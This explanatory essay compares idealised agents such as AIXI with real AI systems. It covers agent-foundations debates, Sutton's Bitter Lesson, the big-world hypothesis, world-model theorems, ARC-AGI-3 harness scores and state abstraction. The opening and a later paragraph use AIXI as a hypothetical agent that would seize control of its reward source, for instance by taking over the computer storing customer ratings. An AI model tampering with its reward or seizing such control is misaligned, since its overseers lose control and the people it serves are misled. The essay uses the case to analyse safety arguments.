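*Modeling versus Implementation* distinguishes modellers, who use an idealised agent to work out what real agents would do, from implementers, who want a theory that somebody will eventually turn into code. AIXI is useful only to modellers. Because it plans to maximise its future reward, they can conclude that it would probably seize control of whatever delivers the reward.

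A commenter on the post proposed a scale with four levels, running from implementation to modelling:

| Level | What the theorems are about | How the real AI is related to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact algorithm in the AI | They are the same, and a computer may even check the proofs against the code |
| 2 | An algorithm that could work in theory but is impractical, for example because rival designs are better | The code is very close in concept, with good arguments that the differences don't affect safety |
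| 3 | An algorithm that inspired the real one | Rules of thumb do much of the work, but there is some reason to hope that they leave the safety properties intact |
| 4 | Something like AIXI, which nobody could run | There is little direct resemblance, but some reason to expect similar behaviour |

The commenter compared level 3 to Q-learning and DQN. Q-learning keeps a table with the estimated value of each action in each state, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. The commenter also thought a single scale was too simple, because it matters how strong the case is that the ideal and real algorithms are alike, whether the theorist has proved her claims or only failed to refute them, and how well she can justify her assumptions.

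For safety, the commenter would like to be as close to level 1 as possible, but another participant thought it unrealistic to hope for better than level 3 or 4. One suggestion for staying close to level 1 is to have a simpler program check a neural network's proposals. The robot's network could propose a path together with a certificate that the path stays a metre away from everybody, and the robot would stop whenever the certificate failed the check. The engineers could then prove things about the checker without understanding the network, but they would still rely on the checker's model of where pedestrians go.

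*Modeling versus Implementation* also attributes to MIRI a plan to build agents on principles its researchers fully understood. A commenter who had helped Issa Rice write a paper on the subject called this "not just misleading, but wrong". He said the researchers hoped to build such agents eventually, but their actual work was to find out what they were confused about. By his account, they gave it up largely because progress was slow and AI based on language models was arriving first. That paper, Rice and Manheim (2022), collects four arguments for MIRI's programme, only two of which, by his count, involve building an agent.

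A model at level 4 is more useful for showing that a plan fails than that it works. Suppose an engineer claims that a robot built to maximise its customers' ratings is bound to serve them well. AIXI would also maximise ratings, but by taking over the computer that stores them. Her argument applies equally to AIXI, so it is wrong. This does not prove that her robot would tamper with anything, since it may be unable to, but she needs a different reason to trust it.

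Showing that a plan works is harder, because the model has to stay accurate however intelligent the agent becomes. *Why Agent Foundations?* argues that some mathematical definitions are good enough for this. Suppose an engineer wants to be sure a device leaks no secrets by radio, and checks that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but a leaked 0 reveals that the secret is 0. Mutual information measures how much one signal reveals about another, and here it is about 0.92 bits. If she reduces it to zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secret from the signal, however clever he is.

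Even a perfect definition covers only the signals that someone thought to include in the model. MIRI describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. Nobody would have predicted this from a simulation that left out radio waves.

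### Momentum and fitness

How much anyone can learn from ideal agents depends on whether intelligence has a simple theory. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, traces the name "realism about rationality" to the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. In September 2018 he used it for the view, which he disagreed with, that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity for both a cannonball and a planet, but an organism's fitness has no similar formula because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

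People then disagreed about the source of their disagreement. *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, by Issa Rice (writing as riceissa, 2020), tried to trace it to how precise a theory of rationality could be. Physics is precise enough for engineers to build one layer of theory on another and still end up with a working bridge. A less precise theory of rationality may clear up a confusion about AI without helping anyone build an AI several layers of theory above it. David Manheim liked the post but disputed how it distinguished precise theories from imprecise ones.

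Ngo's essay *Against strong bayesianism* argues against the view that Bayesian probability defines perfect reasoning and that all good reasoning works by approximating it. Ngo asks the reader to imagine a table that lists the best response to everything an agent could observe in the next million years. A machine that looked up its actions in the table would behave like a superintelligence, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works. He argues that an ideal Bayesian, which simulates every possible universe and compares the results with what it sees, is not thinking either.

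He also points out that copying the ideal can make a person reason worse. An ideal Bayesian never needs to revisit old evidence, because it has already drawn every conclusion from it. It considers every hypothesis, however far-fetched. It gains nothing from predicting a result in advance, because it can update just as well afterwards. People should reconsider old evidence and ignore most far-fetched hypotheses. They should also make predictions in advance, because otherwise they will convince themselves that they knew the result all along.

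One commenter compared the ideal Bayesian to a Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, a Carnot engine turns 1 − 300/600, or 50%, of its heat into work. An engineer can use this limit to reject any design claimed to reach 60%, though knowing it doesn't make a car more efficient. Another commenter had used Bayes' rule similarly on a large company's spelling and grammar checker. The program compared the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis was true with its probability if the hypothesis was false, but it raised the two to different powers, which Bayes' rule gives no reason to do. He traced the difference to test data that had got into the training data, and fixing this made the checker quite a bit better.

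That is only one anecdote, but it suggests a limit to Ngo's objection. He is right that a limited reasoner should not imitate an unlimited one step by step, but it can still use the ideal as a bound on performance or to notice that a calculation makes no sense.

### Mathematics, science or neither

Researchers now call the mathematical study of agents "agent foundations", and they still argue about what kind of subject it is. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes it as not quite mathematics or science, because it studies something in the real world using almost entirely mathematical methods. Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would help him, since the powerful agents he worries about don't exist yet and creating them to study them would be far too dangerous. He compares his work to the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they had computers. A commenter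 on *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* similarly argues that theory has to come first, since nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

An anonymous critic replied to Altair that for every mathematical model that captures something real, there are a million similar ones that don't, and only observation can tell them apart. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, the critic argued, and the theory of computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that mathematics fits neatly. Researchers can already test their theories on humans and current AI models. If a theory applies to neither, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI, which will probably be just as messy.

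The commenter aysja defended reasoning from first principles, citing examples such as Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines. Aysja added that most experiments also fail, and nobody gives up on experiments for that reason. The critic answered that the successful theories in physics had survived because scientists tested them. This seems right, but Altair doesn't deny it. He had not used "experiments" to mean all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he intends to apply his theory once he has one. After a little over three years he did not yet have one, and he thought it might take a few more.

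Other commenters questioned the comparison with computing. Altair had written that Turing worked out computability to build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics set by David Hilbert. If so, theory did come before the machines. But Turing began with a well-defined problem, whereas Altair says he is still looking for the right mathematical objects. Mateusz Bagiński suggested that agents might be more like the complex systems that scientists study with a mix of theorems, simulations and observations.

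Nate Showell compared the field to string theory and asked for a prediction about existing systems. Cole Wyeth replied that he had predicted language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting sequences generated the way Solomonoff induction assumes, and that apparently they are. He called the connection "very loose", and the prediction tests an idealised theory of learning more than a theory of agents. But it shows that people can check some idealisations against existing AI.

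Ngo also joined the discussion and said he had changed his mind. He now holds a view very close to the realism about rationality he used to criticise, and thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

In 2026 *Bunk in AF* argued that asking for "more empirical grounding" in agent foundations is meaningless. According to the paper, either the field is possible without experiments, or it doesn't really exist and researchers should turn whatever is valuable in it into ordinary empirical work. This is reasonable as a claim about proofs, which no experiment can overturn. But a theorem about agents with unlimited memory applies to the delivery robot only if the robot's limited memory makes no difference to the result, and someone may have to examine the robot to find out. Altair wants a theory he can apply, so he will eventually need evidence of this kind, even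 if he has no use for experiments now.

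## Deciding whether more computing power would remove the need to simplify

If a robot's limited memory turns out to matter, its engineers can buy more. Whether that helps depends on why they simplified. A bigger computer can help if they were short of computing power, but it does little if designers simplified because they had too little data, nobody had thought of the right hypothesis, or they had given the agent the wrong objective.

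Suppose the robot keeps getting stuck in crowds outside a school. Its engineers can run some cheap checks, mostly on recordings of past trips.

| Possible shortage | What to try | Sign that this is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Let the planner work on a recorded scene for an hour instead of a tenth of a second | It finds a much better route with the same model |
| Data | Retrain the pedestrian model on half the recordings | Its predictions for new recordings get clearly worse |
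| Hypotheses | Add recordings and watch the errors | The model grows more confident but keeps making the same mistakes |
| A good objective | Talk to the people the robot passed | The robot scores well and they are unhappy |

These checks are rough, and one shortage can hide another. For example, a large network may do worse than a small one until it has more data, so engineers who test it with too little data could wrongly conclude that they don't need more computing power.

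A wrong objective is easy to miss because the robot's score looks fine. Suppose the robot loses 40 points for touching a pedestrian and nothing for frightening one. With a slow computer, it has to stay half a metre away from everybody. A faster computer makes its behaviour worse, because the robot can then predict people's movements well enough to pass within five centimetres of them and save a second.

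### The Bitter Lesson

Arguments that computing power will matter most in the end usually start from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton observes that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to an agent were fixed, so they write their own knowledge of the problem into the program. This always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a rival approach eventually overtakes theirs by using much more computation for search and learning.

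Sutton's main examples are chess and Go, but he finds the same pattern in other fields. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did a lot of computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision researchers wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, and modern neural networks have replaced them.

Sutton objects to simplification by hand. He thinks the world is endlessly complex, so he expects any agent to need good approximations of it, but "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". He would therefore object to an engineer deciding to model pedestrians as gliding discs. A network that learns from a million recordings to ignore the colour of people's coats is also simplifying, but in the way he recommends.

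Even the vision networks Sutton praises have some built-in structure. They use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image, so their designers have assumed that an edge should be detected the same way wherever it appears. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge in principle, but people who are fond of it have tended to neglect learning. He also calls large language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite supply of human writing.

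His examples span decades, but an engineer who has to get a robot working within months, on a battery-powered computer, may never reach the point where hand-built knowledge stops helping.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997, supports only half of Sutton's lesson. It examined over 100 million positions a second, and Sutton is right that this search made it so strong. But Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built it, reported in 2002 that it judged positions by looking for about 8,000 patterns. People had chosen these patterns and grandmasters had helped to prepare its openings, while learning played little part.

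AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, fits the lesson much better. Its developers gave it the rules of chess and no advice on how to play. It played tens of millions of games against itself and trained a neural network to suggest moves and to estimate who was winning. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

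AlphaZero won by leaving out far more than Stockfish did. Its network had learned which moves it could ignore, so it examined a thousandth as many positions. But AlphaZero had done most of its computing before the match began, when DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised processors to generate the practice games.

MuZero followed in 2019 and did not use the games' rules in its search. Instead, it learned a model of each game that predicted only what it needed to choose moves and was not trained to reproduce the board. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned to play 57 Atari video games. Its developers still supplied the legal moves in the current position and the result of each finished game.

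These programs show that an agent can do without human advice about strategy when it can practise millions of times without harm and its results are scored exactly. A delivery robot can't learn about schoolchildren this way, because its mistakes could injure them. It could practise in a simulator, but whoever wrote the simulator would have to simplify how children behave.

### The big world hypothesis

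In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Javed and Sutton argue that the need to simplify is permanent. Javed had already presented the idea in a talk. According to a summary of the talk by Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data. The hypothesis does not cover every problem. Noughts and crosses, for instance, is a small world for any modern computer.

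Javed and Sutton think the hypothesis will remain true as computers improve. One of their reasons, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is that more computing power also means more complex agents in the world, each of which the agent would need to simulate. Suppose the robot shares its street with 20 rival robots that have the same computer. To simulate them all exactly, it would need 20 times the computing power it has, and this would still be true if every company doubled the size of its computers. Sensors also tend to improve along with processors, so a robot with a faster computer is likely to have a sharper camera and more data to process every second.

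If the hypothesis is right, an agent should keep learning for as long as it runs. Suppose the robot can store only one walking speed, and people walk at 0.8 metres per second near the school and 1.6 in the business district. A robot that learned the average and then stopped learning would use 1.2 and be wrong by 0.4 in both districts. A robot that keeps learning would be wrong by 0.8 briefly after each change of district, then become nearly accurate. Javed concluded in a talk that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are the promising ones for big worlds.

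The statistician Leonard Savage thought that Bayesian decision theory applied only to "small worlds", in which a person can list the possible states and assign them probabilities. The economics paper *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) expresses this idea as a ratio N/M, where N measures the complexity of the problem and M the decision maker's memory. Ignoring some possible states completely and using the memory to learn about the rest can be best when the ratio is large, but never when it is small. An agent with little memory may therefore do well to ignore states that an agent with more memory should consider.

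The opposing view is that many real problems have simple solutions, and that a network with more than enough parameters will find them. One reason, given in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, is that deep networks are biased towards simple functions that explain the data. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* argues that this bias can explain why such networks do well on new examples, and that the bias does not come from the particular training algorithm. The robot's problem may be of this kind, since the rule "slow down when somebody is close" handles much of it even though a street contains an astronomical number of atoms.

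The two views are compatible for many tasks, because a huge world can have a simple policy that is nearly as good as the best one. They differ on how much an agent loses by settling for the simple policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers are unsure, although most would agree that the big world hypothesis holds for most real problems today.

Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed for Sequoia Capital, reasonably objected that several companies have trained self-driving cars mainly in simulation, and that this seems to work. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to build those simulators, compare them with real roads and correct them, probably several times. He would like agents to learn their own simulators and correct them from experience. Javed thus concedes that an inaccurate simulator can be good enough to train on as long as someone keeps correcting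 it. The remaining dispute is whether engineers or the agent should make the corrections, and engineers may well be the better choice for a company with one product and a large engineering staff.

### An agent that its environment computes

Javed and Sutton argued for their hypothesis informally. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, try to derive it from the fact that an agent is part of its environment. They start with an environment that can run any computer program and in which each place is affected only by its neighbours. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours.

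A patch of such a grid can be an agent, with some cells receiving input, some acting as memory, and some producing output. The agent is always smaller than its world, because the patch is finite and the grid is infinite. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that no such agent can produce every sequence of inputs and outputs. For instance, an agent with 1,000 possible memory states that receives a constant input must return to an earlier state within 1,000 steps, and from then on it repeats itself.

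They next define a quantity called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "future" is the agent's behaviour over the next T steps and "past" is its behaviour so far. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. An agent that outputs only zeros has an interactivity near 0, because its future is simple. An agent that tosses coins also scores near 0, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent scores highly only if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past.

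Their first theorem puts the highest interactivity an agent can reach between two limits:

αC − c < maximum interactivity ≤ C + c

C is the agent's capacity, α is a fraction below 1, and c stands for constants that do not depend on the agent. A bigger agent can therefore always score higher, but the limit applies to agents of every size. The second theorem shows that an agent using reinforcement learning to raise an approximate version of interactivity is limited by its capacity and, if it stops learning, does worse than it could. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) had already proposed these two conditions as requirements for environments that test continual learning.

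The claim about learning is less surprising than it sounds, because it follows largely from the definition. In the approximate version, the score is the difference between the errors of a frozen predictor and those of a predictor that keeps learning, so it is zero if the predictor stops learning. In the proof for agents in general, an agent has stopped learning only if its memory never changes again. A machine that repeatedly plays a stored random string of 1,000 bits would score nearly 1,000 bits and count as still learning, because its memory changes as it keeps track of its place in the string.

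The theorems also don't show that interactivity matters for a delivery robot. Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, but they call this claim "speculative and philosophical". They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns the most reward. If someone proved this, the theorems would matter much more to engineers.

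The experiment has no outside world, so the network's only input is its own previous output, a list of 1,000 numbers. It is trained to produce outputs that a simple linear predictor has not yet learned to predict but soon could. Networks with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, could not sustain this, and their output had no predictable structure. Networks without ReLU units, which can compute only linear functions, sustained it and produced slowly changing waves. Adding layers to these linear networks raised their interactivity a lot, while widening the layers raised it only slightly.

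The networks had at most four layers and planned ten steps ahead. The training method can become unstable over so many calculations, which the researchers say may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. It is still unknown whether larger ordinary networks would do better with a more stable training method. The theorem about capacity does not depend on this experiment, but it does not settle the practical question, because an agent that cannot produce most possible behaviours can still perform a particular task, such as delivering a parcel.

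### When a simpler model predicts better

A false model can also beat a true one when there is too little data. Suppose the robot starts serving a new street, where trips take an average of 1 minute longer than estimated from the map. Individual trip times have a variance of 25. The engineers don't know the average delay and can estimate it in two ways.

- They can assume that there is no extra delay. The estimate is always 0, so its squared error is 1² = 1.
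- They can take the average of the first n trips. Its expected squared error is 25/n, which is 2.5 after ten trips.

The assumption is false, and the average approaches the true value as trips accumulate, but the assumption has the lower expected squared error until the 25th trip, when the two are equal. After 100 trips, the average's expected squared error is only 0.25. A faster computer would not change these numbers.

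The engineers could do better still by combining the two. If they multiply the ten-trip average by a weight w, the expected squared error is (1 − w)² + 2.5w², which is smallest, at about 0.71, when w is 2/7. To choose a good weight, they need to know roughly how large such delays usually are, which they can learn from other streets. The robot can therefore learn from data how far to simplify, as Sutton would want.

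Investors face a harder version of this problem. The textbook way to choose a portfolio is to estimate each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculate the best mixture. For 25 assets this takes 350 estimates. The simplest alternative is to put the same amount of money into each asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 calculated strategies on seven datasets, and none consistently beat equal shares on later returns. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they worked out that the textbook method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50, and no market stays the same for that long.

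Kritzman, Page and Turkington objected in 2010 that the study had estimated future returns from samples of only five or ten years, which gave implausible figures. They found that calculated portfolios beat equal shares when given more sensible expectations. This is a fair defence of calculating portfolios, but those expectations are also a simplification, which somebody supplies because the recent data are too noisy.

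Very large neural networks seem to contradict this. They can predict well even though they often have far more parameters than training examples, which should make them fit the noise. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that as a model grows, its errors on new data may first fall and then rise, peaking when the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. If the model keeps growing, the errors can fall again, sometimes below their earlier minimum. Researchers call this double descent.

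According to Polson and Sokolov, whose explanation is described in a Chicago Booth article, a large model can start with loose limits on its basic features and tight limits on its complicated ones, and whether double descent appears depends on such starting assumptions. Their example uses the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4 each time" fits these numbers exactly and predicts that 15 comes next. Another rule, which calculates the number after x as −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, also fits exactly but predicts about −19.9. A learner that can represent both rules does no worse than one that can represent only the addition rule, as long as it chooses addition when both fit.

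This suggests that large networks also simplify, but through their starting assumptions and training instead of their size. Counting parameters is therefore a poor way to judge whether a model is too complicated for the data. Testing it on recordings it didn't train on is better. The delay example still applies to large networks, because no network can learn a street's average delay from ten noisy trips without some knowledge from elsewhere.

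### More evidence for the wrong hypothesis

Collecting more data helps only if one of the agent's hypotheses is close enough to the truth. The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian when none of them is true. Under mild conditions, its confidence ends up on whichever hypothesis h has the smallest value of

D(h) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/h(x)]

where p(x) is the true probability of the observation x and h(x) the probability that h gives it. D is zero only for a hypothesis that gives every observation its true probability.

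Suppose half of all pedestrians give way to the robot, but it considers only two possible rates, 30% and 60%. D is about 0.087 for 30% and 0.020 for 60%. If the robot starts with equal confidence in both and then 50 of 100 pedestrians give way, it will think 60% about 800 times as likely as 30%. After 1,000 pedestrians, it will be almost certain that the rate is 60%, which is wrong.

The closest hypothesis may not even lead to the best decision. Suppose the robot should drive on only if the chance that a pedestrian gives way is above 55%. The true chance is 50%, so it should wait. It would wait if it believed the much less accurate hypothesis of 30%, but it drives on if it believes the hypothesis of 60%, which means its choices get worse as it learns.

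If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the robot may never settle on one. For example, its two hypotheses might be that 25% or 75% of pedestrians give way, when the true rate is 50%. Each pedestrian who gives way triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each one who doesn't cuts them to a third. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the odds move up and down at random. However long the robot watches, it will at times be almost sure of 75% and at other times almost sure of 25%.

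More computing power can help if engineers use it to let the robot consider more hypotheses. The robot could consider every rate of giving way from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%, and the true rate would then be on its list. But suppose people give way 80% of the time on weekends and 20% of the time on school days, and the robot keeps no record of the date. No list of fixed rates contains that pattern. Somebody has to think of including the day of the week, or give the robot a learning method flexible enough to discover that it matters.

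### What learned models contain

If learning is to replace simplification by hand, it matters what the learned models contain. A network can predict well without finding the rule behind what it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which it did badly. The formula that best described its outputs was not Newton's law, under which the force falls with the square of the distance. When they repeated the test with different samples of solar systems, they got different wrong formulas.

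This is possible because positions can be predicted without forces. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his description works well for planets but doesn't help calculate how hard the Sun pulls on them. The network was trained to predict positions, so the objective may be the problem, and a larger network with the same objective might only predict positions better. The experiment tests what a network learns easily from a few new examples, so it can't prove that the original network contained no trace of Newton's law.

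*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, because anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out its predictions. This seems to conflict with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it.

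To see how, suppose the engineers want to know what probability the robot gives to a walker continuing to walk when it drives on.

1. They ask it to drive on towards a walker 100 times and give it a choice of two targets. It succeeds either if the walker continues on at most k of those occasions, or if the walker continues on more than k.
2. The robot has to turn left first if it is aiming for "at most k", and right first if it is aiming for "more than k".
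3. They repeat the request with different values of k. A competent robot turns right when k is low and left when k is high.
4. If it switches at about 90, it is behaving as if the probability were about 90%.

The goals in the theorem are sequences of steps, and n is the largest number of steps the agent can handle. The agent's failure rate δ is defined so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

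√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a robot with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 4.5 percentage points when the true probability is 90%. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, the error can be nearly five times that, so a very capable robot may have learned almost nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand trips. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimizing only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any model.

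Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes some of the original assumptions to cover agents that cannot see the whole state and agents that choose at random, provided the random ones succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. He also shows that a model can be recovered from an agent competent at far fewer goals.

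The theorem doesn't contradict what Vafa and colleagues found, because it doesn't cover their network, which predicted sequences and did not pursue goals. The theorem also recovers only a table of probabilities for one environment. A robot could have an excellent table for its own town without having any general law from which it could work out how people walk on ice. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires no more than such a table, since it describes a world model as capturing selected properties relevant to its purpose.

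Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails for a robot that could fall into a canal and be unable to get out. If a world meets all the assumptions but is too large for the agent's memory, the theorem implies that the agent could not be competent at every long sequence of goals, because it could not store an accurate model of everything.

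### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A test of a language model shows how hard it can be to tell which shortage caused a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both cases used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out the model's actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

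| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The headline scores come from different effort settings, so the fairest comparison is along a row, where effort is the same. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter harness raised the score by about 36 points and cut the cost by a third. This suggests that much of the extra computation in the Standard runs repeated reasoning the model had already done. The Standard scores rise from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, so a reader who saw only those might conclude that Astra needed more computation.

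OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With its reasoning kept and its history summarised, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Dropping the oldest messages is a simplification by hand, because somebody decided in advance that old information matters least. Summarising leaves more of that decision to the model, though people still chose to have it summarise.

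Harnesses matter for other models too. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Early reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, and the harness cannot explain it.

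The Provider Adapter harness both keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, so the scores can't show how much of the gain came from each. They also can't settle whether the world is too big for Astra. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic models of the games, with a shorthand for where things were and what each control did. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. But these games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, so a short set of notes can describe one completely. No short set of notes can do that for the robot's street, where some people will change what they do because the robot is there.

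## Choosing which differences in the world an agent can ignore

A delivery robot that can't describe its street completely can still do well if it leaves out the right things. It needs to record whether a pedestrian is looking at her phone, because that affects where she walks, but it will drive exactly as well if it ignores the colour of her coat. Researchers in reinforcement learning have found exact tests for which differences an agent can ignore, and have worked out how much worse it may do if it ignores others.

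### Merging states

State abstraction means treating several states of the world as one. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, describe how to do this to a Markov decision process:

1. Sort the states into groups.
2. Give each state a weight, so that the weights within a group add up to 1.
3. For each action, set the group's reward to the weighted average of its members' rewards.
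4. For each action, take the weighted average of the members' chances of moving into each other group.
5. Find the best policy for this smaller process. In the real world, take whatever action that policy gives for the group that contains the present state.

Suppose the robot merges two states that differ only in whether the pedestrian ahead has an umbrella. If it drives on, it has a 70% chance of getting past her when she has one and a 90% chance when she doesn't. If the two states are weighted equally, the merged state has an 80% chance, which is wrong for both, so this merging is an idealisation. The colour of her coat doesn't affect the chance, so merging states that differ only in coat colour puts nothing false into the model.

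### Five tests for merging

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the existing methods by what two states must have in common before an agent may merge them. Most of the tests use action values. An action's value is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from taking it now and then following a given policy. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises what happens when an agent plans in the smaller model or uses Q-learning in it. Each test in the table is looser than the one above it.

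| Merge two states only if they have the same | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for every action, and the same chance of moving into each group | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| Value for every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| Value for every action, if the agent follows the best policy afterwards | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
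| Best action, and the same value for that action | Finds the best policy | Its estimates may never settle, but the actions it ranks highest are the best ones |
| Best action | Can find a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

An agent that passes the strictest test will get the same answer whether it simplifies before or after predicting. It can predict the next state in full detail and then look up that state's group, or it can look up the current state's group and predict the next group from that. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this test is the same as an existing mathematical notion, the coalgebra homomorphism, which is a map between systems that preserves their behaviour.

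Walsh and colleagues compare three of the looser tests on a small grid. An agent has to walk to a goal, and at any position it can also take two useless actions. One adds 1 to a counter and always carries the same penalty. The other changes a colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. If the counter and the colour can each take 100 values, the full model has 10,000 states for every position on the grid. An agent that keeps the value of every action can drop the counter but not the colour, which leaves 100 states per position. An agent that keeps only the best action and its value can drop the colour too, because changing it is never the best action. An agent that keeps only the best action needs just its horizontal position, but planning with that alone gives it a worse policy.

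Keeping only the best action fails because two states can share a best action and still be worth very different amounts. Suppose the robot can go to the front or back door of a block of flats, and the best action at either door is to ring the bell. Somebody nearly always answers at the front, so ringing there is worth 10, but ringing at the back is worth only 2. Going round to the front takes 1 off the reward, so the robot should go there and get 9. If it merges the doors with equal weights because both call for ringing, the merged door is worth 6. Going to the front then seems to be worth 5 and going to the back 6, so the robot goes to the back and gets 2.

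### The cost of approximate merging

Exact tests often leave an agent with nothing to merge. In one of Abel and colleagues' test tasks, which had 100 states and random transitions, no two states had identical action values. They therefore allow an agent to merge states if the value of each action, under the best policy, differs by at most ε. They prove that an agent that plans in the smaller model loses at most

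2ε / (1 − γ)²

of its total discounted reward. The proof has three steps.

1. Merging can add an error of up to ε at every step the agent looks ahead. Later errors count for less, just as later rewards do, so the estimated value of an action is wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ).
2. The agent may overestimate a bad action by that much and underestimate the best one by the same amount. A single wrong choice therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
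3. It may make a wrong choice at every step. Adding up the discounted losses means dividing by 1 − γ a second time.

Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). The bound on lost value is useless once it reaches that figure, because no agent could lose more anyway.

| Discount factor γ | Most a policy can be worth | Bound on the loss | Bound is useless from |
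|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | ε = 0.05 |
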